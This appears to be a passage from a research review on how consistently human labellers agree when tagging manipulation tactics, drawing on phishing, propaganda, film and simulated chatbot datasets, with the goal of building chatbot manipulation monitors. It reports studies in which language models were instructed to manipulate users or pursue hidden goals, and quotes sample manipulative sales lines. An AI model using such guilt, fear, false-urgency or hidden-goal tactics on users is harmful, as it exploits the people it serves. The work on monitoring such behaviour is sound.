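*Quantifying Psychological Sophistication of Malicious Emails* (Longtchi, Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which four doctoral students in cybersecurity graded 1,036 phishing, scam and spam emails, after training that included 52 practice emails. They counted the cues for eight techniques, including urgency. They also rated from 0 to 5 how skilfully the attacker had used seven broader tactics, including "immediacy" and "claim to legitimate authority". Alpha was 0.712 for the counts and 0.605 for the ratings.

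Longtchi and colleagues then removed 2,384 outlying grades and reported higher alphas of 0.822 and 0.768. Removing the grades that differ most from the others is bound to raise agreement, so only the original figures show how consistently the four students graded.

Even the original figures may overstate agreement, because each combines several techniques or tactics. Attention-grabbing features such as bold text were common in these emails, and personal details were rare. Graders who knew only this would agree somewhat more than chance by giving high counts for the first technique and low counts for the second. A single alpha for all eight techniques can therefore hide poor agreement about which emails contain urgency. For one example email in the paper, the students counted 1, 2, 0 and 0 urgency cues.

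For *Lumen* (Shi, Silva and colleagues, 2021), nine trained undergraduates coded texts that included phishing emails, news articles and Russian propaganda adverts on Facebook. After two practice tests with discussion, they all labelled the same 260 texts for Cialdini's principles and several other features. Kappa ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. They then divided the remaining texts among themselves, so most texts in the final dataset have labels from only one coder each.

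| Study | Material labelled by more than one person | Urgency or scarcity | Authority | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saka and colleagues | 50 emails, two labellers | Kappa 0.80 | No label; kappa 0.96 for the organisation named | No label |
| Longtchi and colleagues | 1,036 emails, four labellers | Alpha 0.712 for cue counts, combined with seven other techniques | Alpha 0.605 for ratings, combined with six other tactics | Counted within a broad "persuasion" technique |
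| Shi and colleagues | 260 texts, nine labellers | Within the overall kappa range of 0.40 to 0.90 | Within the same range | Within the same range |

Authority might be difficult to code because its definitions are broad and vary between studies. Shi and colleagues' codebook covers judges and police officers, but also banks and the phrase "Autopsy says". Longtchi and colleagues' graders counted executive job titles, expert opinions and the logos of trusted brands. *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024), an analysis of 200 phishing emails, includes orders phrased as imperatives among its cues for authority, so even "Click here" could count.

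Labellers' own knowledge also affects their labels. Longtchi and colleagues examined 159 emails on which the students' grades varied especially widely, and 87 of them involved impersonation. They suggest that a student's grade depended on how familiar the student was with the impersonated person or company. The same could happen when a chatbot cites an institute that one labeller respects and another has never heard of.

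Reciprocity has even vaguer examples. *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (van der Heijden and Allodi, 2019) illustrates it with a company that mentions its hard work on security and then asks customers to help keep their accounts safe. Its example of liking is a company that says it cares about customers' security and then asks them to confirm their identity. A coder could easily swap the two labels. The chatbot's line "I already made you a free plan, so at least try it" is a much clearer case of reciprocity because it states both the favour and the request.

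Van der Heijden and Allodi trained a statistical model on 99 labelled emails and used it to analyse more than 80,000 reported emails. One of them labelled the 99 for all six of Cialdini's principles, and the other independently relabelled 20 of them in machine translation. Those 20 are weak evidence that the labels are reliable enough for this use, because a single disagreement changes raw agreement by five percentage points.

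Loose definitions may also affect how common a tactic seems. Saka and colleagues found urgency cues in 35% of their emails, and *Persuasion and Phishing* found scarcity in 34%. Shi and colleagues found scarcity in 65% of theirs, but their label combined scarcity, urgency and "opportunity", and one of their examples is an invitation to click for live updates. The three teams used different emails, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap.

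All of these studies used emails selected because they were malicious, so labellers could look for a deadline without asking whether it was genuine. People building a chatbot monitor can't skip that question, because some deadlines in ordinary chatbot conversations are real. Urgency cues are probably also much rarer there than in phishing emails, and that rarity would lower kappa, as it did for Ana and Tom.

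### Ten strategies for asking for a donation

*Persuasion for Good*, a dataset from 2019, is closer to chatbot exchanges because it consists of conversations. In each of its 1,017 online dialogues, one person tries to persuade another to donate some of their earnings from the study to the charity Save the Children. Human coders labelled around 300 of the dialogues with ten strategies, such as logical, emotional and credibility appeals. Petrova and colleagues report that the coders' alpha was above 0.70, which is higher than the lower of Krippendorff's two cut-offs.

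The task probably made it much easier for coders to agree. Every persuader wanted the same thing, so coders never had to work out what a message was for. They were trained and chose from a short, closed list that included labels made for this setting, such as "donation information". They also didn't have to judge whether an appeal was fair, so they could label "Children are going hungry" as an emotional appeal without deciding whether the persuader was exploiting anyone's feelings.

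When Petrova and colleagues used language models to relabel all the dialogues with their 41 strategies, threats, pressure, urgency and scarcity together made up only 0.2% of the persuaders' turns. An alpha from such a narrow setting therefore provides almost no evidence about whether people agree when labeling urgency.

Reciprocity does occur, but it too is hard to separate from other tactics. Petrova and colleagues give the example of a persuader who welcomes a donation and offers to match it, which could equally be a promise on Marwell and Schmitt's list. Petrova and colleagues note that nobody has measured how well people agree when labeling with a set of 41 persuasion strategies, so the agreement figure for ten strategies may not hold for the longer list.

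### Marking propaganda word by word

Propaganda researchers have often given annotators a harder task. For the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, which Giovanni Da San Martino and colleagues published in 2019, annotators marked the exact phrases in news articles that used any of 18 techniques, such as name-calling, loaded language and appeals to fear. Agreement was low at first, at 0.30 to 0.34 for the phrases alone and 0.24 to 0.28 for the phrases together with their techniques, according to *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026).

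These figures are values of gamma, an agreement measure designed for labellers who choose their own stretches of text. If Ana highlights "This price ends tonight" and Tom highlights only "ends tonight", gamma counts this as a partial match. The calculation finds the pairing of their highlights with the lowest total penalty, adding penalties for different boundaries, different labels and highlights without a partner. It then compares that total with the penalty expected from randomly placed highlights, so gamma can be read like a kappa or an alpha.

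Marking words is harder than judging a whole text because coders can disagree in more ways. Two coders might both think an article is propaganda but highlight different paragraphs, or highlight the same sentence but start at different words. They also have to notice every instance in a long article, whereas one glaring instance may be enough to judge the whole article. Software has a similar difficulty. When Jose and colleagues switched their classifier from finding phrases to judging sentences, its score on a measure combining precision and recall rose from 0.30 to 0.82.

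After the corpus annotators consolidated their work with a third person, gamma was 0.42 to 0.76 for phrases and 0.39 to 0.74 for phrases with techniques. These higher figures depend on a version that people agreed on together, so they don't measure how well two people agree when they work independently. The initial figures are the more relevant warning for a monitor that quotes a sentence as evidence for each flag.

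Jose and colleagues also tested agreement on 200 new articles written by the language model Llama 3.1. One member of their research group labelled all 200, and two others labelled 100 each. On whether an article was propaganda, kappa was 0.85 for one pair and 0.81 for the other. But these articles were unusually easy to sort, because the researchers had told the model either to take an extreme, one-sided position or to be neutral and objective.

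The same three people had earlier labelled 500 real news articles, again with one person reading them all and the others reading half each. Their first attempt gave kappas of 0.62 and 0.60. After they discussed their disagreements and labelled the articles again, the kappas rose to 0.87 and 0.84. They had therefore already worked out a shared view of what propaganda is when they labelled the Llama articles. Newcomers with the same written definitions might well have started nearer 0.6.

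Agreement on individual techniques in the Llama articles was more mixed. The researchers compared how many times each person found a technique in an article, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for similar counts. Agreement was highest for appeals to fear, at 0.78 and 0.77 for the two pairs. Exaggeration or minimisation scored 0.56 for both, and "doubt", meaning an attack on someone's credibility, scored 0.46 and 0.30. The team excluded "doubt" from its later analysis because the automated detector agreed poorly with people on it, with kappas from 0.03 to 0.37.

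Even these technique figures come from a fairly lenient comparison, of counts per article. If Ana and Tom each find three appeals to fear in an article, they agree perfectly, even if they highlighted six different sentences.

SemEval, a series of public competitions for language software, has extended this work. Its 2021 task covered 22 persuasion techniques in memes, and its 2023 task covered 23 in news articles in several languages. The 2023 organisers labelled whole paragraphs, so labellers did not have to mark exactly where each technique began and ended, but they still had to choose among 23 techniques.

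Longer lists also leave fewer examples of each technique. Jose and colleagues used only six of the original corpus's 18 techniques, because those six made up 75% of the marked passages and some of the others had as few as 15 examples. Fifteen examples are too few to measure reliably whether people agree on a technique, or for a classifier to learn much from.

### Which tasks produce agreement?

Comparing figures from different studies is risky because the material, the labellers and the measures all differ. Comparisons within one study are safer:

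| Study | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Saka and colleagues | Spotting explicit threats: 0.96 | Spotting urgency cues: 0.80 |
| Longtchi and colleagues | Counting cues: 0.712 | Rating how well an attacker used a tactic: 0.605 |
| Jose and colleagues | Deciding whether an article is propaganda: 0.81 to 0.85 | Counting each technique: 0.30 to 0.78 |
| Propaganda Techniques Corpus | Marking phrases: 0.30 to 0.34 | Marking phrases and naming the technique: 0.24 to 0.28 |

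Coders agree more when the answer is visible on the page, such as a company name or an expiry date. They agree less when they have to assess skill or judge whether a claim is exaggerated, which may require knowing the facts behind it. Naming a technique is harder than noticing that something is wrong, especially if the list of techniques is long or some of them overlap.

Several of the highest figures also come from small groups who had helped write the codebook or had already talked through their disagreements, so Krippendorff's warning about deceptively high agreement applies to these figures. A company that gives the same codebook to new labellers should expect lower agreement.

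A manipulation monitor like the one in the meal-planning example combines most of the features that make coding difficult, because it has to find the relevant sentence, choose among similar tactics and rate the severity of each. Two trained people would probably agree that "This price ends tonight" mentions a deadline, and a kappa of about 0.80 for urgency cues is a reasonable hope if the codebook covers only explicit wording. That agreement wouldn't show that they also agree on whether the deadline is manipulative, a judgment that coders who worked only with phishing emails never had to make.

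## How far do people agree on manipulation in conversations?

Researchers usually ask labellers first whether anyone in a conversation is being manipulative, and then which tactics that person used. Trained labellers tend to reach a kappa or alpha of about 0.6 on the first question, and they usually agree less on the second. Most of the evidence comes from film scripts, television and simulated chats that researchers selected or generated because they were likely to contain manipulation.

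### Films, reality television and courtrooms

Wang and colleagues trained 17 students to label the film dialogues in *MentalManip*, and three students labelled each dialogue. They first judged whether it was manipulative and, if they thought it was, chose up to three of eleven techniques. Fleiss' kappa for the first judgement was 0.596.

According to the published counts, the three students split two to one on 1,085 of the 4,000 dialogues, so two students agreed about 82% of the time on average. A second student would have agreed with 86% of "manipulative" labels but only 73% of "not manipulative" labels, partly because most of the dialogues were labeled manipulative.

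Wang and colleagues give no kappa for the techniques, but their counts partly show how often students agreed on them. A majority of students found manipulation in 2,818 dialogues, and at least two named the same technique in 2,154 of these (76%). In 802 of the 2,818, exactly two students found manipulation, and they named a technique in common only 51% of the time.

It is hard to say whether 51% is good, because that depends on how many techniques each student ticked. Two people who each picked one of the eleven at random would match 9% of the time. If each picked three at random, they would share at least one 66% of the time.

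Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, used the same eleven techniques to label *MultiManip*, a set of 220 three-person dialogues from the reality show *Survivor*. Five trained students labelled each dialogue, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.429. This figure covers twelve labels, the eleven techniques and "non-manipulative", so students who both saw manipulation could still disagree about the technique. It therefore isn't directly comparable with the figure for Wang and colleagues' students. The students could also give a dialogue several labels, which the standard formula doesn't allow for, so the exact value is hard to interpret.

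Khanna and colleagues also report how many of the five students, on average, agreed on a label. The average was 3.02 for non-manipulative dialogues. For the techniques, it ranged from 2.77 for brandishing anger down to 1.78 for feigning innocence, all below the three needed for a majority. The final label was the most common one, so two students out of five could be enough to decide it.

Courtroom dialogue allows a clearer comparison between agreement on whether a conversation is manipulative and agreement on which techniques it uses. *CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues, 2025) presents *LegalCon*, a set of 1,063 conversations from US Supreme Court transcripts, other courts and television court shows. Its four authors labelled the conversations themselves, drawing partly on inferences from language models, and later relabelled 100 of them independently to measure agreement. Kappa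 was 0.68 for whether a dialogue was manipulative and 0.59 for who the main manipulator was. Alpha was 0.41 for the techniques, even though they labelled techniques only in dialogues they had marked as manipulative.

### Simulated chatbot conversations

Contro and colleagues built *ChatbotManip* to help people develop monitors for chatbots, so its material is closer to the meal-planning example. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 wrote both sides of each conversation from a prompt containing a scenario, several possible outcomes, and the one the chatbot should steer the user towards. In one scenario, an airport assistant has to sell a family a fast pass through security by making them feel guilty.

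The prompt also contained one of nine instructions. Seven named and defined a tactic, one told the chatbot to be persuasive, and one told it to be helpful. The scenarios covered consumer choices, personal and career decisions, past referendums and controversial propositions.

The seven labellers reviewed 553 of these conversations, rating general manipulation as well as each tactic. Most conversations had only one reviewer, so the researchers measured agreement on a subset of 100 that three people had each rated:

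| Label | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| General manipulation | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Fear enhancement | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Gaslighting | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Negging | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| All labels together | 0.49 | 0.56 |

None of the alphas reaches 0.667, the lower of Krippendorff's cut-offs. Several of the AC1 figures are much higher. Reciprocity pressure, for example, has an alpha of 0.29 and an AC1 of 0.74. If both figures came from the same yes-or-no labels, the labellers agreed on about 81% of conversations, and the less common answer, presumably "present", made up about 16% of their labels. When one person reported reciprocity pressure, a second would have agreed only about 40% of the time. The high AC1 would mostly reflect conversations in which nobody saw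 the tactic.

The same calculation is much more reassuring for general manipulation. Labellers would have agreed on about 87% of conversations and called about 78% of them manipulative, and a second person would have confirmed a "manipulative" label about 92% of the time.

These percentages are only illustrative, because the gaslighting row doesn't fit the assumption behind them. With yes-or-no labels, AC1 should not be lower than alpha, because chance agreement is at most 50% in the formula for AC1 and at least about 50% in the formula for alpha. But for gaslighting, AC1 is 0.24 and alpha is 0.38. Contro and colleagues may have calculated alpha from the seven-point ratings, giving partial credit for near misses, and calculated AC1 differently.

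The choice of measure also affects which tactics look unreliable. Contro and colleagues describe agreement on the tactics as moderate except for gaslighting and guilt-tripping, which have the two lowest AC1 figures. By alpha, which is the better guide for fairly rare tactics, agreement is lowest for negging and almost the same for emotional blackmail as for guilt-tripping.

The alpha of 0.49 for all labels together overstates how much labellers agree. It is higher than the alphas of six of the seven tactics, whose average is 0.33. As with the pooled figures for phishing emails, labellers can get a high pooled score partly by knowing which labels are common.

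A high detection rate alone doesn't show that labels are reliable, because a person who saw gaslighting in every conversation would catch every instructed case. When the chatbot's prompt named a tactic, the labellers usually found it, from 61% of the time for emotional blackmail to 92% for gaslighting. But they also found gaslighting in 56% of the conversations whose prompt only asked the chatbot to be persuasive.

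### Scoring how manipulative a conversation is

Some studies collect scores instead of yes-or-no labels. For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected conversations in which 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In four of the six conditions, the chatbot had a hidden goal and was instructed to use manipulative tactics. The goal was either harmful, such as making the user more dependent, or beneficial.

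Two trained annotators rated 17 of these conversations from 1 to 5 for manipulation. They gave the same rating to only six (35%), but alpha was 0.61 because it treated the ratings as ordered, so close ratings counted as partial agreement. If it had treated them as unrelated categories, alpha could not have exceeded about 0.21.

The annotators' ratings still separated the four manipulative conditions from the two ordinary ones almost perfectly. The annotators seem to have disagreed more about the degree of manipulation than about which conversations were worse. They agreed more when rating how far the chatbot had pursued its hidden goal, giving the same rating to 13 of the 17 conversations, with an alpha of 0.80. But with so few conversations, each one accounts for about six percentage points of raw agreement.

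A wider scale gives people more room to differ. For *CogManip*, Yue and colleagues trained 14 graduates and divided them into seven pairs. Each pair independently scored 240 simulated conversations, giving each of fifteen strategies up to 10 points, so a conversation's total could reach 150. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120. Even people in the same pair, who read the same conversations, had different scoring habits.

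Yue and colleagues dealt with this by standardising each person's scores to the same average and spread. Suppose Ana's totals average 20 with a standard deviation of 10, and Tom's totals average 70 with a standard deviation of 20. If Ana gives a conversation 30 and Tom gives it 90, both scores become +1, and Ana and Tom appear to agree exactly.

Standardising the scores is reasonable for comparing conversations, since both people found this one worse than usual. But it doesn't help anyone set a threshold, because it removes the difference between Tom's and Ana's scores. A monitor that flags totals above 50 would flag this conversation on Tom's scores but not on Ana's.

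### Labelling a sales pitch without judging it

One way to make labeling easier is to ask people what a chatbot does, without asking whether it is manipulative. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, used this approach in experiments where people chose an e-book. They picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored" and, in some conditions, told the chatbot to promote them. They then looked for six strategies that make a book more appealing and five that make it less appealing.

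If the chatbot warns that a novel has a slow start, a reader can't tell from that description alone whether the warning is honest advice or an attempt to steer the customer to another book. But the researchers could compare sponsored and unsponsored books. When they told the chatbot to persuade, it used caveats and warnings 55 percentage points more often for unsponsored books. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so the quality of the books is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

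Two people labelled 75 product descriptions to test how consistently people could recognise these strategies. Their alpha for "negative fabrication", or false claims that make a book look worse, was a perfect 1.00, but only because neither found any cases. The score therefore doesn't show whether they would agree about a real one.

Rare strategies are hard to test with a sample this small. Outright false claims in favour of a book, for example, appeared about three percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books. If 3% of descriptions contained such a claim, 75 descriptions would include about two, and a single disagreement could change alpha a great deal.

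### Is it easier to agree on "whether" than on "which"?

The studies that asked about both manipulation and tactics mostly point the same way:

| Study | Text | Labellers | Is it manipulative? | Which tactic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 4,000 film dialogues | 17 students, three per dialogue | Kappa 0.596 | No kappa; at least two students shared a technique in 76% of dialogues with a manipulative majority |
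| Khanna and colleagues | 220 reality television dialogues | Five students | Kappa 0.429 for both questions combined | See left |
| Sheshanarayana and colleagues | 100 courtroom dialogues | The authors | Kappa 0.68 | Alpha 0.41 |
| Contro and colleagues | 100 simulated chatbot conversations | Three per conversation, from a group of seven | Alpha 0.61 | Alpha 0.17 to 0.59 |
| Shen and colleagues | Real people's chats with GPT-4o | Two trained annotators | Alpha 0.61 for a rating from 1 to 5 (17 conversations) | Alpha 0.47 (98 turns) |

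Two readers could agree that a message is manipulative but disagree about which tactic it uses. In an example from *ChatbotManip*, a chatbot for running meetings tries to sell its premium version through negging, telling the user that without the upgrade, meetings can feel "almost like you're not quite hitting your stride as a leader". One reader could easily label this negging and another fear enhancement.

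Part of the pattern follows from arithmetic, though. If labellers choose a technique only after saying yes, two people who name the same technique have also agreed that there was manipulation, but two people who agree that there was manipulation may name different techniques. Raw agreement on whether there was manipulation therefore can't be lower than raw agreement on the complete answer, however clearly the techniques are defined. Kappa and alpha correct for some of this because they adjust for chance agreement, which is less likely with eleven options than with two.

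*ChatbotManip* avoids the problem because its labellers rated every tactic separately. It also uses the same people, conversations and measures for both questions, so it is probably the best test. All seven tactics had a lower alpha than general manipulation, but the difference for peer pressure was only 0.02. Some of the other differences may exist because individual tactics were rarer than general manipulation, which lowers alpha even if labellers are equally accurate. Under AC1, agreement on peer pressure, emotional blackmail and reciprocity pressure was close to agreement on general manipulation.

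Shen and colleagues provide little evidence that people agree more on whether a conversation is manipulative than on which tactic is used. Their annotators chose the same tactic for 55% of turns but gave the same manipulation rating to only 35% of conversations. The rating has the higher alpha only because its alpha gives partial credit for ratings that are close. Without that credit, it would be at most 0.21, well below the 0.47 for tactics. The study does show that the annotators roughly agreed on how manipulative a conversation was.

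Detailed labels can also be reliable, with agreement above an alpha of 0.4. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes an annotation scheme with 49 codes for harmful behaviour and emotional overreliance in conversations with AI companions. Before the annotators resolved their disagreements, the median alpha was 0.76 across the 36 codes where it could be calculated, and only two codes fell below 0.60. The other 13 codes had no confirmed examples, so their reliability is unknown.

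Giving labellers better evidence may also improve agreement. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.782 between two people who labelled information manipulation in conversations, using a full packet of evidence for each one. The test had no comparison group that saw only a clip, so it doesn't show how much the extra evidence helped. For the meal-planning chatbot, the equivalent might be the app's price list.

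Even simple yes-or-no questions don't guarantee agreement. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), paid online workers read transcripts of AI systems talking to each other and said whether each of four mechanisms of influence was present. Two workers rated each of 53 transcripts. They gave the same answer 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27. The workers had annotation experience but had not trained together as a small team, so their answers may better reflect how strangers would apply a codebook.

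People probably agree more easily on whether a conversation is manipulative than on which tactic it uses, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the tactic and the measure. Agreement that a conversation is manipulative can also hide disagreement about why, which matters for monitoring. In the meal-planning conversation, Ana might object only to the deadline and Tom only to the line about the free plan. Both would label the conversation manipulative, so they would count as agreeing. But if a monitor flagged the conversation and quoted the deadline as evidence, Tom would agree with the flag but not with the evidence.

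### How selection affects the figures

All of these datasets probably contain far more manipulation than ordinary conversation does. Wang and colleagues, for instance, searched film scripts for 175 phrases such as "you are too sensitive" and used a classifier to find likely cases. As a result, about 70% of their dialogues were labelled manipulative by a majority of annotators.

As with Ana and Tom's labels, kappa would be lower if manipulation were rare. Two people who were each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, would agree on 82% of dialogues, the same rate as Wang and colleagues' students. If only 2% of the dialogues were manipulative, their kappa would fall from about 0.60 to about 0.12.

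The real drop might be smaller. Because of the way Wang and colleagues searched, even their harmless dialogues often resembled manipulative ones. Most everyday conversations, such as a request for a lasagne recipe, should be easier to recognise as harmless. Selecting dramatic material can therefore make harmless dialogues harder to label, even though it can also raise kappa.

Staged conversations tend to be easier to label when the staging produces a sharp contrast. In *ChatbotManip*, most prompts told a model to demonstrate a named tactic, and labellers found manipulation in 84% of those conversations, compared with 10% of those whose prompt asked for helpfulness. Conversations in which the chatbot was only told to persuade were probably more ambiguous, and labellers found manipulation in 75% of them. Contro and colleagues say that these made up 10% of the dataset, although the share is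 closer to 20% in their breakdown of annotations. A company's real sales chatbot might produce almost nothing but conversations of this kind.

Khanna and colleagues also selected their *Survivor* scenes for contrast, asking a language model to extract conversations with either a particular technique or no manipulation. Scenes that were hard to place in either group were less likely to reach the students, yet their agreement was still only moderate.

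*LegalCon* has a different problem, because its labellers were also its authors. They designed the labels and used them on the whole dataset before testing their agreement on 100 dialogues. Krippendorff's warning about shared background applies too, so outsiders given the same definitions might not reach 0.68.

Removing disputed items can raise measured agreement even when the labelling has not improved. If Wang and colleagues had dropped half of the 1,085 dialogues their student labellers disagreed on, kappa would have risen from 0.60 to about 0.76. They kept those dialogues when calculating the published figure, which matches the counts for all 4,000 dialogues. However, those 4,000 were left after a quality review of 4,876 candidates, so the published kappa may still be somewhat too high.

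The smaller version of their dataset goes further by keeping only dialogues on which all annotators agreed, so agreement on it is necessarily 100%. Sheshanarayana and colleagues also tried to limit *LegalCon* to conversations with a majority consensus. If they removed the others before choosing their 100 test dialogues, their agreement figures are inflated too.

Labels that labellers agree on are useful for training a classifier to recognise clear manipulation. They are less suitable for estimating how often a deployed monitor will be right, because the monitor also has to classify conversations that labellers disagree on, which made up 27% of the total in *MentalManip*.

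## Why do labellers disagree, and how much can training fix?

Some disagreement comes from carelessness or a badly written codebook, and better preparation can remove much of it. But labellers also disagree because the transcript leaves out facts they need, or because they differ on how much pressure is acceptable. The three sales lines in the meal-planning conversation involve these problems to different degrees.

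### What the words show and what labellers must guess

In the transcript, the chatbot says "This price ends tonight" just after the user asks for time to think. The transcript doesn't show whether the price will really rise, whether the same offer will be back tomorrow, or whether the chatbot would have mentioned the deadline to someone who hadn't hesitated. Ana labels the line false urgency because the deadline came up only when the sale was at risk. Tom doesn't, because the chatbot mentioned it once, briefly, and a user deciding whether to wait would want to know. Both read the line carefully, but Ana assumed the deadline was fake and Tom assumed it was real. The app's price history could show which of them is right.

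Labellers have to guess more about "Experts recommend Premium". The user had asked whether Premium was better, and the chatbot's answer gives no reason and names nobody. Labellers can't tell whether the experts exist, whether the company paid them, or whether they recommended Premium or just planning meals in advance. Ana labels the line false authority because the user can't check the claim and it avoids the question. Tom assumes that the company has some dietitians' endorsements on file, and considers the line a lazy but ordinary advertising claim. Seeing the endorsements would help, but if two dietitians had praised the product, Ana and Tom could still disagree about whether "experts recommend" was an exaggeration.

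Authority can also come from tone, which people don't always notice. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) tested whether people could identify the traits of eight versions of a chatbot, written to have different personalities. Of the 23 people who saw a version meant to sound optimistic, authoritative and emotional, 96% recognised its attitude but only 57% recognised its authority. Guessing between two options would give about 50%.

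The reciprocity line is the most explicit of the three. "I already made you a free plan, so at least try it" contains a favour, a request and the word "so" connecting them. A labeller might wonder whether the chatbot made the plan to create a debt, since the user had asked for it and the app may give one to everybody. Ana flags the line because "so" presents a free service as something the user has to repay. Tom reads it as saying that the user has seen a sample plan, knows roughly how good the app is, and might as well try the rest. Company records wouldn't settle this, because Ana and Tom disagree about what the sentence means.

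The same split can happen with guilt, fear and gaslighting, as these invented lines show:

| Tactic | Chatbot's line | What the transcript shows | What a labeller must guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | "Your children deserve better than frozen pizza" | The chatbot ties the purchase to the user's duty as a parent | Whether the children eat badly enough to make the remark fair |
| Fear | "A diet like yours can lead to heart disease" | The chatbot mentions a serious health risk | Whether the risk is real for this user, and how large it is |
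| Gaslighting | "I never said the plan was free" | Whether the chatbot did say so, if the labeller has the whole conversation | Whether a false denial is part of a strategy or a software error |

Ana could reasonably flag all three lines and Tom none of them. Tom might think that a doctor would give the same warning about heart disease, and that the chatbot lost track of what it had said. Gaslighting is unusual because the transcript can prove the chatbot's statement false. Even then, labellers may disagree about whether a false statement is enough to count as gaslighting.

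Transcripts of speech also lose tone of voice. Khanna and colleagues give a hard case from a *Survivor* dialogue, in which one contestant asks another, "Do you want to ask me that question again?" The question could be a threat or exasperation. Their labellers reported that anger is hard to recognise in text because people often convey it through their voices.

### Six causes of disagreement

These examples involve several different causes, and training works on only some of them:

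| Cause | Example | What could help | Can training remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Tom is tired and misses the line about experts | Breaks, checks and feedback | Mostly |
| Vague definitions | The codebook doesn't say whether a real deadline can be "false urgency" | A written rule | Only once the rule exists |
| Overlapping categories | A warning about missing the offer fits both urgency and fear | Allowing two labels, or merging the categories | Partly |
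| Missing facts or context | Nobody has seen the price history | Supplying it, or allowing "can't tell" | No |
| Different thresholds | Ana flags mild pressure and Tom only strong pressure | Shared examples of borderline cases | Often, by adopting a common convention |
| Different values | Tom thinks adults can ignore sales talk, and Ana expects more restraint from a chatbot | A decision about which standard to apply | No, but it can teach people to apply the chosen standard |

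Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, divide the causes in a similar way. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Their five causes are labellers' errors, ambiguous instructions, items with too little information, subjectivity, and labellers unsuited to the task. They recommend retraining only for errors. For ambiguity and subjectivity they suggest better instructions or a revised set of labels, and for missing information, changing or filtering the data.

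Choosing the wrong remedy can be useless and unfair to labellers. If nobody could have known whether the deadline was real, replacing Tom with someone else won't help. Harvey and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers often treated every label with low agreement as an error. Some rejected the work of large numbers of labellers, who then went unpaid.

In practice, slips and thresholds are hard to separate. Wang and colleagues report that their students grew tired during long sessions and began to see manipulation too readily, and that some students had a higher threshold for manipulation than others. Khanna and colleagues' labellers found harmless conversations useful as a baseline, and warned that people who saw too few of them might overestimate manipulation. A person's threshold may therefore change with the material, even if the codebook stays the same.

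Labellers can't reliably identify their own weak points either. Wang and colleagues' students rated their confidence in each answer, and the more confident students didn't agree with others more often. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.21), but with only 17 students it could easily be due to chance. Khanna and colleagues' students said in their feedback that feigning innocence was fairly easy to identify, yet they agreed on it less than on any other technique. Elsewhere, the same paper lists it among the techniques the students found difficult.

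The most detailed count of the causes of disagreement comes from research on toxic comments. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three people label each of nearly 3,000 Reddit comments, recording whether it was toxic and what it implied. The English-language labellers then reviewed 47 comments, this time seeing each other's answers, and tried to explain every disagreement. They had originally all given the same answer for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their mistakes and counted different but compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of the comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were differences of perspective.

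Labellers often gave different but compatible answers. For a comment about an earthquake in Turkey, one labeller recorded criticism of President Erdoğan and another recorded criticism of the Erdoğan government. When labellers were asked what type of claim a comment made, compatible answers explained the disagreement for 23% of comments, and mistakes explained it for 11%. A manipulation codebook that allows only one tactic per message would create the same kind of false disagreement when a message uses two tactics and labellers choose different ones.

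These figures probably overstate how much the labellers agreed. Schouten and colleagues examined only comments on which the three had already agreed about the most basic questions, including whether the comment was toxic. People who can see their colleagues' answers may also be too willing to call them correct.

A simpler check is to have the same person label the same item again some weeks later. If Ana flags the deadline both times and Tom flags it neither time, their disagreement probably isn't due to a slip, though they may still be reading a vague definition differently. Researchers rarely do this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 reported one.

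### Which remedies work?

It is hard to say how much training improves manipulation labels, because Wang and colleagues and Khanna and colleagues trained all their labellers before measuring agreement and so had no untrained group for comparison. Training doesn't guarantee strong agreement. Khanna and colleagues gave their five students training sessions, worked examples and a reference manual, and advised them to label no more than 20 dialogues a day, but the students' kappa was still only 0.429.

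Discussion has a clearer effect. When Jose and colleagues' labellers discussed their disagreements about propaganda and relabelled the same articles, their kappas rose from about 0.6 to about 0.85. But agreement after a discussion may only show that people remember what they decided, or that one of them was more persuasive or more senior. Agreement between people working separately is better evidence that the text and the codebook were enough to lead them to the same answer.

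A fairer test is for labellers to discuss one set of items and then label a new set separately. Jose and colleagues came close to this when they later labelled articles written by a language model. Their agreement stayed high, but those articles were unusually easy to classify. Even if a shared understanding carries over to new items, it may stay within the group. If Ana convinces Tom that any deadline counts when it follows a request for time to think, they need to put that rule in the codebook, or the next labeller won't know it.

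Merging categories can raise agreement even without discussion. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied how 14 language models respond when a user disputes their answer. Two experts independently labelled 100 replies in a single round. One label recorded whether the model maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. The experts agreed on this label for 69% of replies, with a kappa of 0.54. When the researchers combined "maintain" with "soften" and "drop" with "replace", kappa rose to 0.67.

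The experts hadn't changed any labels. Much of their disagreement had been about how far a model had revised its claim, and merging the categories removed those disagreements. Merging can never lower raw agreement, but it always discards a distinction. That does no harm if the distinction doesn't affect what happens next. A monitor that sends every suspicious sales message to the same reviewer may not need to separate urgency from fear. But if its codebook merged real deadlines with fake ones, Ana and Tom would agree more often only because they no longer had to decide whether a deadline was real, which is the important question.

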